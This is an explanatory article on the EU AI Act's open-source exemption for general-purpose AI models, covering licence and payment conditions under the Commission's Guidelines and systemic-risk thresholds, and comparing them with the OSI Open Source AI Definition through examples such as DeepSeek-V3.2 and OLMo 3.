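# What Counts as Open-Source AI: The EU AI Act and the OSI Definition Compared

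## What the AI Act exempts open-source models from

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products by other firms, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Developers who bring such a model to the EU market must document it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Developers of some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, so a developer's obligations depend partly on what counts as open source.

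The AI Act exempts the developer of a general-purpose AI model from up to three duties if anyone can download the model, its licence is free enough, and it is not among the most capable models. The developer does not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or separate documentation for firms that build on the model, and a developer from outside the EU does not have to appoint a representative inside it. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training.

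When people download a model, they mainly get its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that the model learned in training and that anyone needs to run or adapt it. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, whatever its licence lets them do with the model and whatever else the developer withholds. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains the Open Source Definition for software and approves the licences that meet it. Since October 2024 it has also had a separate definition for AI. The AI Act gives the OSI no role and does not include "open source" among its own definitions, so the term's meaning has to come from the wording of the exemption, the recitals (the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law) and official guidance.

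The main guidance is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ("the Guidelines"). They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces Chapter V, through its AI Office, and has committed to basing its enforcement on the Guidelines, so developers have to plan around its interpretation until a case reaches the Court.

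The duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies even to a model given away for free, if the supply is part of a commercial activity. The Guidelines count a first upload to a public repository as placing a model on the market, and the provider is then the developer, not the site that hosts the files. A developer can avoid the role by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU, in which case a firm that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider. People who fine-tune a downloaded model (train it further on their own data) usually have no duties under Chapter V. The Commission treats them as providers of a new model only if they change it significantly, and its indicative test is whether they used more than a third of the computation used to train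 the original.

### The wording of the exemption

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) exempts them from the duty to appoint a representative. The European Commission's *Article 53* page reproduces the text from EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, as consolidated on 27 July 2026. To qualify under Article 53(2), a provider must release the model under a "free and open-source licence" that allows access, usage, modification and distribution. The provider must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights, along with "the information on the model architecture, and the information on model usage". Architecture means the design of the network, such as the number and type of its layers. Models with systemic risk do not qualify. Article 54(6) sets the same conditions.

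Under Recital 102, users must likewise be able to "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" the model or modified versions of it. The Commission interprets this to mean that a licence that withholds any one of these rights is not free and open-source, and that the provider must then meet the full set of duties. Under Recital 103, the provider also may not charge for the model.

To qualify for the exemptions, a model must meet both the licence and the publication conditions. A developer who releases weights under a very permissive licence still doesn't qualify without describing how to use the model, nor does one who publishes everything but forbids redistribution. Under the Guidelines, the usage information must cover at least the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means others need to integrate it into their own systems.

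Nothing in these conditions calls for the training data or the code that trained the model.

### What falls away and what stays

| Duty | Provision | Under the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities | Article 53(1)(a) | Lifted |
| Documentation for developers who build the model into AI systems | Article 53(1)(b) | Lifted |
| Authorised representative in the EU, for non-EU providers | Article 54 | Lifted |
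| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Article 53(1)(c) | Stays |
| Public summary of training content | Article 53(1)(d) | Stays |

The exemption removes substantial paperwork. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Guidelines, the documentation for authorities must otherwise cover the model's architecture, training process, training and testing data, computing resources and energy consumption. The documentation for downstream developers covers intended tasks, integration requirements and where the data came from, and the provider must keep both sets up to date for as long as the model is on the market. The exemption also spares non-EU providers from having to appoint an authorised representative by written mandate before the model reaches the EU market, a duty set out in the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers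 of General-Purpose AI Models*.

Recital 102 justifies the exemptions on the grounds that open models can help research, innovation and growth in the EU, and that a provider who publishes weights, architecture and usage information has already achieved a high level of transparency. A firm that wants to build on the model can inspect and test it directly.

That second reason does not extend to training data. A file of weights does not show which books or websites the model learned from, or whether the developer had the right to use them. In the recital reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, the legislators acknowledged that an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the data set or about how the developer complied with copyright law. The training summary and the copyright policy therefore remain mandatory for open-source models, and the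 Guidelines repeat this reasoning. EU copyright law lets rightholders opt out of text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis on which model training depends, and the policy must in particular ensure that the provider finds and respects these opt-outs. An author whose work may be in the training data has the same interest in this whether the model is open or closed.

The transparency argument justifies only part of the exemption. Published weights and a description of the architecture do not show how much energy the training used, how the developer ran it or what the internal tests found, and the Act does not require exempt providers to publish this information in place of the documentation. Exempt providers must still cooperate with the Commission and national authorities under Article 53(3), which has no open-source exception. The AI Office can also request information from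 them, so they may have to answer questions about training even though they did not have to prepare documentation in advance.

### Why systemic risk ends the exemption

The Act puts the most capable models in a special class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. They must also meet all the obligations in the table, even if they release the model under an open-source licence.

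Under recital 104, transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to exempt the provider of a model with systemic risk from the Act's obligations. The open-source exemption rests on the idea that openness already supplies information, but the Act also requires providers of these models to assess and reduce the risk, which publishing the weights does not do by itself.

A model belongs to the class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For models trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 7 × 10^23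 FLOP with 8 billion parameters and about 6 × 10^24 with 70 billion, both below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters, it gives about 3.6 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

Under the Commission's indicative criterion, a model counts as general-purpose AI if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of models below that threshold normally have no Chapter V duties to be exempted from. The exemption therefore matters mostly for models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes many open-weight models but not the largest.

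The "cumulative" total includes the computation used for the main training run, fine-tuning, and generating private synthetic data, even data the developer later discards. The Guidelines exclude the computation used to train the "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one, so a distilled model could be more capable than its total suggests. The Commission can, however, designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

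Providers should estimate their compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the compute threshold for systemic risk. With the notification, they may argue that the model lacks top-level capabilities or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. They must prove this, and the Commission does not accept existing or planned safety measures as grounds for removing the classification. The additional duties for systemic-risk models apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the model is no longer classified as posing systemic risk once the provider learns of the decision, and an open-source provider can then rely on the exemption again.

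### Neighbouring rules and the 2026 amendments

Article 2(12) contains a different open-source exemption for AI systems, the finished applications that people build with models. It exempts free and open-source systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules of Article 50. Because of these limits, Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exception surprisingly limited. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation on the security of products with digital elements, has its own definition of free and open-source software, which is based on openly shared source code.

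The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but left the open-source exemption unchanged. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. In the adopted text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the only change to Chapter V removes the Commission's power under Article 56(6) to give a code of practice general validity. The duties in Articles 53 and 54, the fines in Article 101 and the dates for general-purpose AI models are unchanged. The delay to December 2027 and August 2028 applies to high-risk AI systems.

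One amendment outside Chapter V affects open models. The reworded Article 25(4) requires anyone who supplies an AI model for use in a high-risk system to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the system's provider will get. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. So from December 2027 at the earliest, an open-source provider who owes no documentation under Article 53 may have to provide some of the same information under Article 25. It is unclear how this would work if the system's provider simply downloaded the model.

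### Dates and fines

The duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's life, so an update to an older model does not bring the deadline forward unless it involves a new large training run. These providers do not have to retrain their models. If information about old training data is missing, or would be disproportionately hard to recover, they have to disclose and justify the gap.

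The Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to take measures or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore EUR 15 million for any provider, including a small open-source developer, unless its turnover exceeds EUR 500 million.

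The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Firms that build AI systems on a general-purpose AI model can also complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) if they believe the model's provider has breached Articles 53 to 55. A firm that asks for documentation and is told the model is exempt can use this channel to challenge that answer. If the licence does not qualify for the exemption, a provider who released the model after 2 August 2025 was required to supply the documentation from the day of release.

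## The Commission's conditions on licences and payment

Whether a provider must provide documentation therefore depends largely on the model's licence terms and how the provider earns money from the model. The European Commission interprets both conditions in paragraphs 76 to 92 of the Guidelines, starting with the licence.

The Commission treats any grant of permissions under stated terms as a licence. It describes free and open-source licensing as a way of using copyright to spread a model widely and encourage others to develop it further. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, because a computer, not a person, produces them. This probably does not matter for the exemption, since a provider can grant permissions whether or not it holds copyright in the weights.

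### The four rights

The Commission defines each of the four rights that a licence must grant: access, use, modification and distribution.

Access means that anyone interested can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions. Providers may still run reasonable safety and security checks, such as verifying users' identities, if the checks do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. A blanket refusal of users from certain countries would probably fail this condition.

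The provider must guarantee not to use its intellectual property rights to restrict how people use the model or to charge them for using it. Paragraph 80 allows only two kinds of condition, attribution (crediting the developer) and share-alike terms, which require people to release modified versions under the same or comparable terms. Anyone must also be free to modify the model, without payment or other restrictions, and to pass it on, usually on condition that they credit the authors and keep the copyright notice.

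Under paragraph 82, recipients should also be able to release their modified versions on different terms, including closed, proprietary ones. Paragraph 80 allows share-alike terms, which stop people from closing a modified version, and the Commission makes the freedom to relicense "without prejudice to" the restrictions in that paragraph. In legal drafting, this means that paragraph 80 prevails, so permissive and share-alike licences both qualify. A company can fine-tune a model under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which requires little more than attribution, and sell the result as a closed product. Under a share-alike licence such as the GNU General Public License, it has to pass on the same freedoms if it distributes the result. Paragraph 82 would still exclude a licence that forbids closed versions without preserving those freedoms, such as one that requires every modified version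 to be non-commercial.

The Commission is less clear about what may trigger a share-alike term. Its example is an obligation that applies when someone distributes the model. The GNU Affero General Public License also applies when someone lets others use a modified version over a network, which is how many companies offer AI models. The Commission introduces its example with "could include", and paragraph 84, which does not mention distribution, allows terms that require people to share their improvements. A share-alike term triggered by network use therefore probably qualifies too.

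### Terms that disqualify a licence

In paragraph 83 the Commission gives four examples of terms that cost a provider the exemption:

- a limit to non-commercial or research-only use
- a ban on distributing the model or its components
- a requirement to get an additional licence once a product passes a certain number of users
- a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for specific uses

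Developers use terms like these to let people download a model while keeping its commercial value for themselves. For example, the French company Mistral released its coding model Codestral in 2024 under a licence that allowed research and testing but required a separate agreement for commercial use. Meta's Llama licences contain the best-known user threshold. The list is not exhaustive, so an unlisted term can still disqualify a licence under the four rights.

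### Safety restrictions and the OpenRAIL licences

The Commission's position on harmful uses is less clear. Paragraph 80 allows no restrictions on use beyond attribution and share-alike terms. But paragraph 84 requires a licence only to "generally" permit use for any purpose, and allows specific safety terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

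Paragraph 84 makes sense only as an exception to paragraph 80, because its permission for safety terms would otherwise have no effect. The drafting history supports this reading. The European Commission's consultation text of April 2025 had no such permission, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares that text with the final version, lists the permission among the changes.

The OpenRAIL licences (Open Responsible AI Licenses) show how the exception might work. They let anyone download, use, modify and redistribute a model, including commercially, but they forbid certain uses and require anyone who redistributes the model to pass on those restrictions. The best known is CreativeML Open RAIL-M, under which the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. Suppose a developer released a new general-purpose AI model under the same terms.

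Some of the licence's bans fit paragraph 84 well. It bans exploiting or harming minors and uses that discriminate against people on the basis of legally protected characteristics. Both terms are specific, protect fundamental rights, and leave nearly all legitimate uses open.

Other terms are much broader. The licence forbids using the model to provide medical advice or interpret medical results, even if the model is highly accurate and a doctor checks every answer. It also forbids generating information for use in law enforcement, asylum processes or the administration of justice. The AI Act prohibits a few uses in these fields, such as predicting crime purely from a person's profile, but it classes many others as high-risk and permits them with safeguards. A developer would have to explain why a total ban is proportionate when the legislators thought safeguards were enough. The ban on using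 the model to "disparage" others could cover a harsh restaurant review, which poses no significant risk to anyone's safety or rights.

The licence also asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. This applies whatever the user does with the model, so it is hard to defend as a restriction on dangerous applications. It could easily conflict with the right to use the model freely, since a company may have good reasons to stay with a version it has already tested.

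The Guidelines contain no rule for a licence with one excessive term among several acceptable ones. Because a licence fails if it withholds any of the four rights, a provider could lose the whole exemption over a single overbroad ban. CreativeML Open RAIL-M is therefore a risky choice, but a shorter licence of the same type, with a few narrowly worded bans, has a good chance of qualifying. The OSI does not accept restrictions of this kind.

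Paragraph 84 also has little support in the Act. The only conditions in recital 102 are that the original provider is credited and that the terms of distribution are the same or comparable, and Article 53(2) does not mention safety restrictions. A developer who uses an OpenRAIL licence is relying on the Commission's tolerance, and a court could take a stricter view.

### What counts as payment

A provider with a suitable licence can still lose the exemption by monetising the model. Recital 103, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 103* page, excludes AI components provided "against a price or otherwise monetised". Under the recital, monetisation includes technical support and other related services, whether or not the provider offers them through a software platform. Publishing a model on an open repository does not by itself count as monetisation.

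The Commission's examples in paragraph 86 all involve people who have to pay, or look at advertisements, to get or use the model:

- The provider allows free academic use but charges for commercial use or for use above a certain scale, which the Commission calls dual licensing.
- The model does not work or is not accessible without paid support or another paid service tied to the model or its security.
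- Users have to buy support, training or maintenance to get access.
- The provider hosts the model only on its own site and charges for access, or gives free access and shows paid advertisements.

Software companies often use "dual licensing" in another sense. They offer a program to everyone under a share-alike licence and sell a second licence to customers who want to keep their changes closed. The Commission's description does not fit this arrangement, because even a large company can use the program commercially without paying if it accepts the share-alike terms. A model provider that did the same would have a good argument that it still qualifies.

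Under paragraph 87, the Commission also treats personal data as payment if people can obtain or use a model only by letting the provider process that data, unless the processing serves purely to keep the model secure and brings no commercial gain. This limits the identity checks that paragraph 79 allows. A developer may verify users to prevent abuse, but not if it then passes their email addresses to its sales team.

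Paid services that people can decline do not count as payment for the model, as long as the model stays free and usable. Under paragraph 88, a provider may sell support, plug-ins, update systems and premium versions with advanced features.

Another exception covers transactions between microenterprises, which under the EU's standard definition have fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most EUR 2 million. Both parties must be microenterprises, so the exception does not cover a nine-person laboratory that charges large companies for commercial use. Such a laboratory could plausibly train a general-purpose AI model. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for a modern AI chip, reaching 10^23 FLOP takes about 70,000 chip-hours, or roughly $140,000 if chips rent for $2 an hour.

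### A company that sells optional hosting

Suppose a company trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, this takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the criterion for general-purpose AI and well below the threshold for systemic risk. The company publishes the weights in a public repository under Apache 2.0, with a description of the architecture and instructions for use. It earns its money by hosting the model for customers who prefer not to run it themselves and by selling support contracts.

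The company qualifies for the exemption under the Guidelines. Anyone can download the weights and run them without paying, so hosting and support are optional. The company would lose the exemption if it moved the weights to its own site and charged for access, or if it released them in a form that ran only with a paid subscription. Its customers' prompts may contain personal data, but people who download the weights do not have to provide any, so paragraph 87 should not apply.

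The outcome is less certain if the company also sells a premium version whose weights it keeps secret. Under paragraph 88, selling that version does not mean the open version is monetised. But the Commission counts all versions a provider develops from the same large training run as one model, and the Guidelines do not cover the case where one version is open and another closed. The exemption in Article 53(2) requires published weights, so the company should expect to have to provide documentation for the premium version.

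Recital 103 is less favourable to this company than paragraph 88. Hosting is arguably a service "through a software platform, related to the AI component", and the recital does not distinguish between optional and compulsory services. Read literally, the recital would exclude the company even though its model is free to everyone.

### Publishing the model and its documentation

Under paragraphs 90 to 92, the published weights and information must be clear and detailed enough, and in a suitable format, for people to exercise the four rights. A developer that publishes weights in an undocumented format, or gives the integration instructions only to paying customers, would fail this condition. An outside developer must be able to build something with the information, but it need not be as extensive as the documentation from which the provider is exempt.

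### How much legal weight the conditions have

The Guidelines do not bind the courts, but they limit what the Commission can do. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about competition fines, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from rules it has published for its own conduct without risking a breach of equal treatment or legitimate expectations. The company that sells optional hosting could therefore invoke paragraph 88 if the Commission tried to fine it on a stricter reading of recital 103. The Court could still adopt the stricter reading for everyone later.

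The ban on monetisation has a weaker basis than the four rights because it appears in a recital, not in Article 53(2). In *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989), the Court held that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (1998), it held that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it added that a recital cannot be used to interpret a provision in a way clearly contrary to its wording.

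A provider could argue from these cases that the Commission has added a condition. Article 53(2) sets requirements for the licence and for publication, but none for the provider's business model. The "free" in "free and open-source" traditionally refers to freedom, not price, and ordinary open-source licences let people sell copies. The provider could also cite *Könecke* (1984), in which the Court required a clear and unambiguous legal basis for any penalty.

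The Commission can reply that "free" is ambiguous and that recital 103 clarifies it without contradicting the article. The legislators wrote there that monetised components should not benefit from the open-source exceptions, and the Court usually interprets exceptions narrowly.

This dispute makes little difference for most of the Commission's examples, because they do not meet the article's own conditions. A provider that charges for commercial use has not given everyone the right to use the model, and one that puts the weights behind a paywall has not made them "publicly available". The recital matters when the weights are free but the provider earns money through advertisements, personal data or paid services. The Commission has already accepted optional services, so its position is most open to challenge on advertisements and personal data. The provider has the better argument there,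 at least if the licence is permissive and the weights are public, because transparency is the Act's main reason for lifting the documentation duties and neither practice makes the model less transparent.

### Changes since the April 2025 consultation

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) was a working document that set out the AI Office's preliminary approach. The Commission then relaxed several conditions in the final text.

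| Point | April 2025 consultation | July 2025 Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Access | No payment or other restrictions | Reasonable safety checks allowed |
| Restrictions on use | Attribution and comparable terms only | Proportionate safety restrictions also allowed |
| Examples of disqualifying terms | None | Four |
| Paid support and services | Monetisation, except between microenterprises | Monetisation only if people need them to use the model |
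| Personal data | Allowed only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability | If required for access or use, allowed only for the model's security |
| Indicative criterion for general-purpose AI | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |

The change on paid services matters most to companies. Under the April text, associated services had to be free too, so the company in the example would have lost the exemption by selling hosting. The final text is stricter about the permitted purposes for personal data, but its rule applies only when people have to provide data to get or use the model.

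The higher compute criterion also helps small open-source developers, because many of them no longer need an exemption. The Commission said in a footnote that several of its earlier reference models below 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and research non-profits and were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

The Commission does not appear to have revised these paragraphs since. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the Guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. But its summary matches the text of 18 July 2025, with the same compute criterion and exemption, so the dates are probably mistakes.

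The AI Office's FAQ does not resolve the difficulties either. In the version on the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission repeats that the licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution "without monetisation" and refers readers to the Guidelines. It does not discuss safety restrictions or optional services, but it promises to review the Guidelines regularly.

The AI Office will probably contact a provider with a doubtful licence informally before imposing any fine. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify after August 2026. It plans to use its formal powers when these discussions are not enough.

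## The OSI definition and where it parts from the EU test

The Commission's conditions mainly concern what people may do with a model and whether they have to pay for it. The OSI also wants people to know enough about how the developer made an AI system to change it properly. Its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) 1.0, released on 28 October 2024, therefore requires much more material than Article 53(2), including the training code and a detailed account of the training data. A developer doesn't have to meet the OSAID to qualify for the exemption, and meeting it may not be enough.

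### What the definition requires

Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an AI system is open source if everyone is free to use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. These freedoms come from the older Free Software Definition.

The harder task was deciding what a developer must supply. The OSI's definition for software requires source code, in the form that a programmer would prefer for making changes. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody had a clear idea of what the equivalent was for AI, so the OSI set out to find one with volunteers from the wider community. They settled on three components:

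- Data Information, a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system
- the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data
- the parameters, including the weights

Data Information must cover all the training data, even data the developer cannot share. The developer has to explain where the data came from and how it was selected, labelled and processed. The developer must also list all training data that is publicly available or that others can get from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to find it. A hospital that trained a model on patient records could keep the records private, but it would have to describe them well enough for another hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

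The code must be under an OSI-approved licence. For the parameters and the Data Information, the definition requires OSI-approved "terms" rather than a licence, because it is unclear whether parameters need one. The terms must still guarantee the four freedoms, so they cannot ban particular uses, though they can include share-alike conditions.

The requirements are the same whether a developer releases a whole system, a model or only the weights. Weights count as "open source weights" only if the developer also releases the Data Information and code. Someone who has only the weights can fine-tune the model but cannot remove a questionable source from the training data and retrain. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) warns that the original developer's decisions then become defaults for everyone who builds on the model.

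The OSI's FAQ is stricter than the definition on one point. It says that developers must share any training data that people can legally copy, modify and reshare. The definition requires a description of all the data and a list of what is available elsewhere, but it does not require developers to publish the data themselves. This matters if a developer has compiled a shareable dataset that nobody else hosts. Because the definition is the operative text, that developer could probably comply by describing the dataset well, without publishing it.

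### The 2024 trial

Before the release, volunteers tested the definition on twelve existing systems. Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Ai2), Amber and CrystalCoder (both LLM360) and T5 (Google) passed. The volunteers thought BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass if their developers changed the licences or legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components, incompatible terms or both.

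Mixtral and BLOOM failed the OSI definition for opposite reasons. Mistral had released Mixtral's weights under Apache 2.0, an acceptable licence, but had not published the data information or training code. The BigScience project had documented BLOOM extensively but used an OpenRAIL-type licence, which restricts use.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the OSI said at the time that they were not certifications. The OSI reviews legal documents and does not assess individual AI systems, so when a developer says that a model meets the OSAID, there is usually no official ruling to check.

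### The dispute over training data

Many free-software advocates wanted the definition to require the training data itself. Kühn (2024), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, argued in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that without stronger rules on training sets the public cannot reproduce how developers build these systems. He considered publicly available, freely licensed training sets the ideal, but was not sure they were the only acceptable option. His main complaint was that the OSI had adopted a definition too early. The software definition followed at least twelve years of widespread industry use of free software, and he thought the OSI should have issued only recommendations for AI until people understood the subject better. He warned that the OSI will find it very hard to tighten a lenient definition once companies rely on it.

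Luca Antiga, chief technology officer of Lightning AI, argued in BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) that if training data is a model's source code, or a significant part of it, the OSAID permits open-source AI with closed source.

Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open-source software, also opposes the OSAID and has written a post on how to apply the original definition to AI. A year after the OSAID's release, he told FOSS Force (2025) his main objection: an AI that remembers conversations turns its users into open-source contributors, and many of them would rather keep their use private. He also said that companies still called models open source when they were not, and that most AI vendors had not accepted the OSI's authority.

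The OSI disputes that training data is equivalent to source code. Its volunteers found that people who modify AI systems need the code for training and data processing more than the original data. The OSI also argues that developers often cannot legally publish the data. Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament who works on developer policy at GitHub, explains the copyright problem in *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information*.

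EU law lets developers copy protected works for text and data mining, but not republish them. For example, if the author of a web page has reserved all rights but has not opted out of text and data mining, a developer may train a model on the page but may not post the page in a public dataset.

Public-domain works do not fully solve this problem, because the public domain differs between countries. Reda's example is the first version of Mickey Mouse, which is free to use in the United States but still protected in Germany under an 1892 treaty. A developer who copies a work has to follow the law of the country where the copying happens, while one who posts it online has to follow the law of every country where people can open the page. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, added in All Things Open's *For the good of us all* that a data requirement would rule out open-source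 AI trained on private data such as medical records.

Reda's argument shows that a strict data rule would deny the label to many lawfully trained models. Developers could still release these models under another name, so the rule would not make them illegal, contrary to what Reda suggests at one point. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) similarly proposed reserving "open source" for models with open data and using a different term for the rest. The OSI could also have chosen a tiered standard like the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, but it wanted a yes-or-no test.

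The choice made little difference in the 2024 trial. According to the OSI forum post *The Open Source AI Definition used in the wild*, every system that qualified had released its training datasets. This weakens the argument that a data requirement would have been impossible to meet. But developers can release data without having the right to do so. Pythia's training set, the Pile, included a large collection of pirated books, which its host took down in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group.

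Some companies object that the definition is too demanding. Meta publicly rejected it in October 2024, saying there was no single definition of open-source AI and that earlier definitions did not capture the complexity of current models. Meta was challenging the OSI's authority, and did not explain why a developer could not describe its training data. Open Future suggests two commercial reasons for secrecy: competition over data sources and fear of copyright claims.

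Few developers of popular models meet the standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the OSI requires. In 2024, Mozilla's Ayah Bdeir defended the OSI's compromise by arguing that a purer standard, which no model builder would meet, could backfire. Mozilla's sample suggests that the compromise has much the same problem.

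The OSI may revise the definition, but it has not published a new draft, and version 1.0 is still current. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week* says that a new two-year programme will explore possible updates. The OSI scheduled discussions of the definition's future in Raleigh and Barcelona in October 2026, and its first fellow, Gabriel Toscano, presented a review of open-source AI that year, according to its *ATO 2026* (2026).

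### The two tests side by side

| Point | EU exemption | OSAID 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No data required for the exemption, but all providers must publish a summary | Data Information required, but not all the data itself |
| Code | Information on architecture and usage | Complete code for processing data, training and running the system |
| Restrictions on use | Narrow safety restrictions allowed under the Guidelines | None allowed |
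| User verification | Reasonable safety checks allowed | No specific rule, but people must not need permission to use the system |
| Payment | No charge for the model; optional paid services allowed under the Guidelines | No explicit rule on price |
| Share-alike terms | Allowed | Allowed |
| What the test covers | A general-purpose AI model without systemic risk | An AI system, a model or weights alone |

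A model can meet either test without meeting the other. A model with public weights and a narrow ban on dangerous uses can qualify for the exemption but cannot meet the OSAID. A fully documented model under Apache 2.0 can meet the OSAID and still fall outside the exemption because its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it.

The OSI looks at the materials and the terms of release, while the Commission also looks at how the provider makes money. Two companies could therefore release equivalent models under the same licence, and only one of them might qualify under the EU test.

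A model with no licence fails both tests. Toscano (2025), in *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, analysed about 20,000 models on the repository Hugging Face and found that nearly 60% of those labelled "open" had no licence.

### Data Information and the EU training summary

The training summary that the AI Act requires from every provider is much less detailed than Data Information, though the two may sound similar. Under the template the Commission published in July 2025, providers give the amount of training data in broad bands, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text, and name the large public datasets they used. They also state whether they used licensed data, scraped websites, user data or synthetic data.

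A provider must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that scraped two million domains would name 200,000 of them, while a small company would name 1,000. Under the OSAID, both would have to list all the publicly available data and where to obtain it.

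The difference follows from the purpose of each document. The EU summary is meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest exercise their rights. Under recital 107, it should be comprehensive but not technically detailed, to allow for trade secrets. A newspaper could use the summary to find out that a developer had scraped its site, but the summary leaves out most of the domains and the code that filtered the text, so an engineer could not rebuild the dataset from it.

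In the summary, providers must describe how they respected opt-outs from text and data mining and what they did to remove illegal content. The OSAID does not specifically require this information. A developer with complete Data Information would therefore still have to fill in the template, but would already have done most of the work.

### Public weights without data or training code: DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025 under the MIT licence. It published the weights, a technical report on the architecture and code for running the model, but not the training data or the complete training code. The model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it and its predecessors on roughly 17 trillion tokens in total. The rule of thumb puts the training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold for systemic risk.

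DeepSeek appears to qualify for the EU exemption because the MIT licence grants all four rights and the paid service that hosts its models is optional. The company still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. The model clearly fails the OSAID, because a skilled person could not build an equivalent system from what DeepSeek has published.

A model's licence can change from one version to the next. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 under a custom licence with restrictions on use. Toscano describes a Qwen licence that restricts products with more than 100 million active users, a type of term that disqualifies a model under the Guidelines. But Alibaba released the Qwen3 models in 2025 under Apache 2.0.

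### Fully documented models: OLMo and Apertus

The non-profit Ai2 released OLMo 3 in November 2025 with its weights, training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The model and code are licensed under Apache 2.0. The largest version has 32 billion parameters, and training it on about 6 trillion tokens took roughly 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. OLMo 3 appears to pass both the EU test and the OSI definition. Its predecessor met the OSI definition in the OSI's trial.

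Ai2 has disclosed far more than DeepSeek, but both get the same exemption under the AI Act. Once a developer has published the weights and the required information, the exemption gives it no further reason to publish its data or training code.

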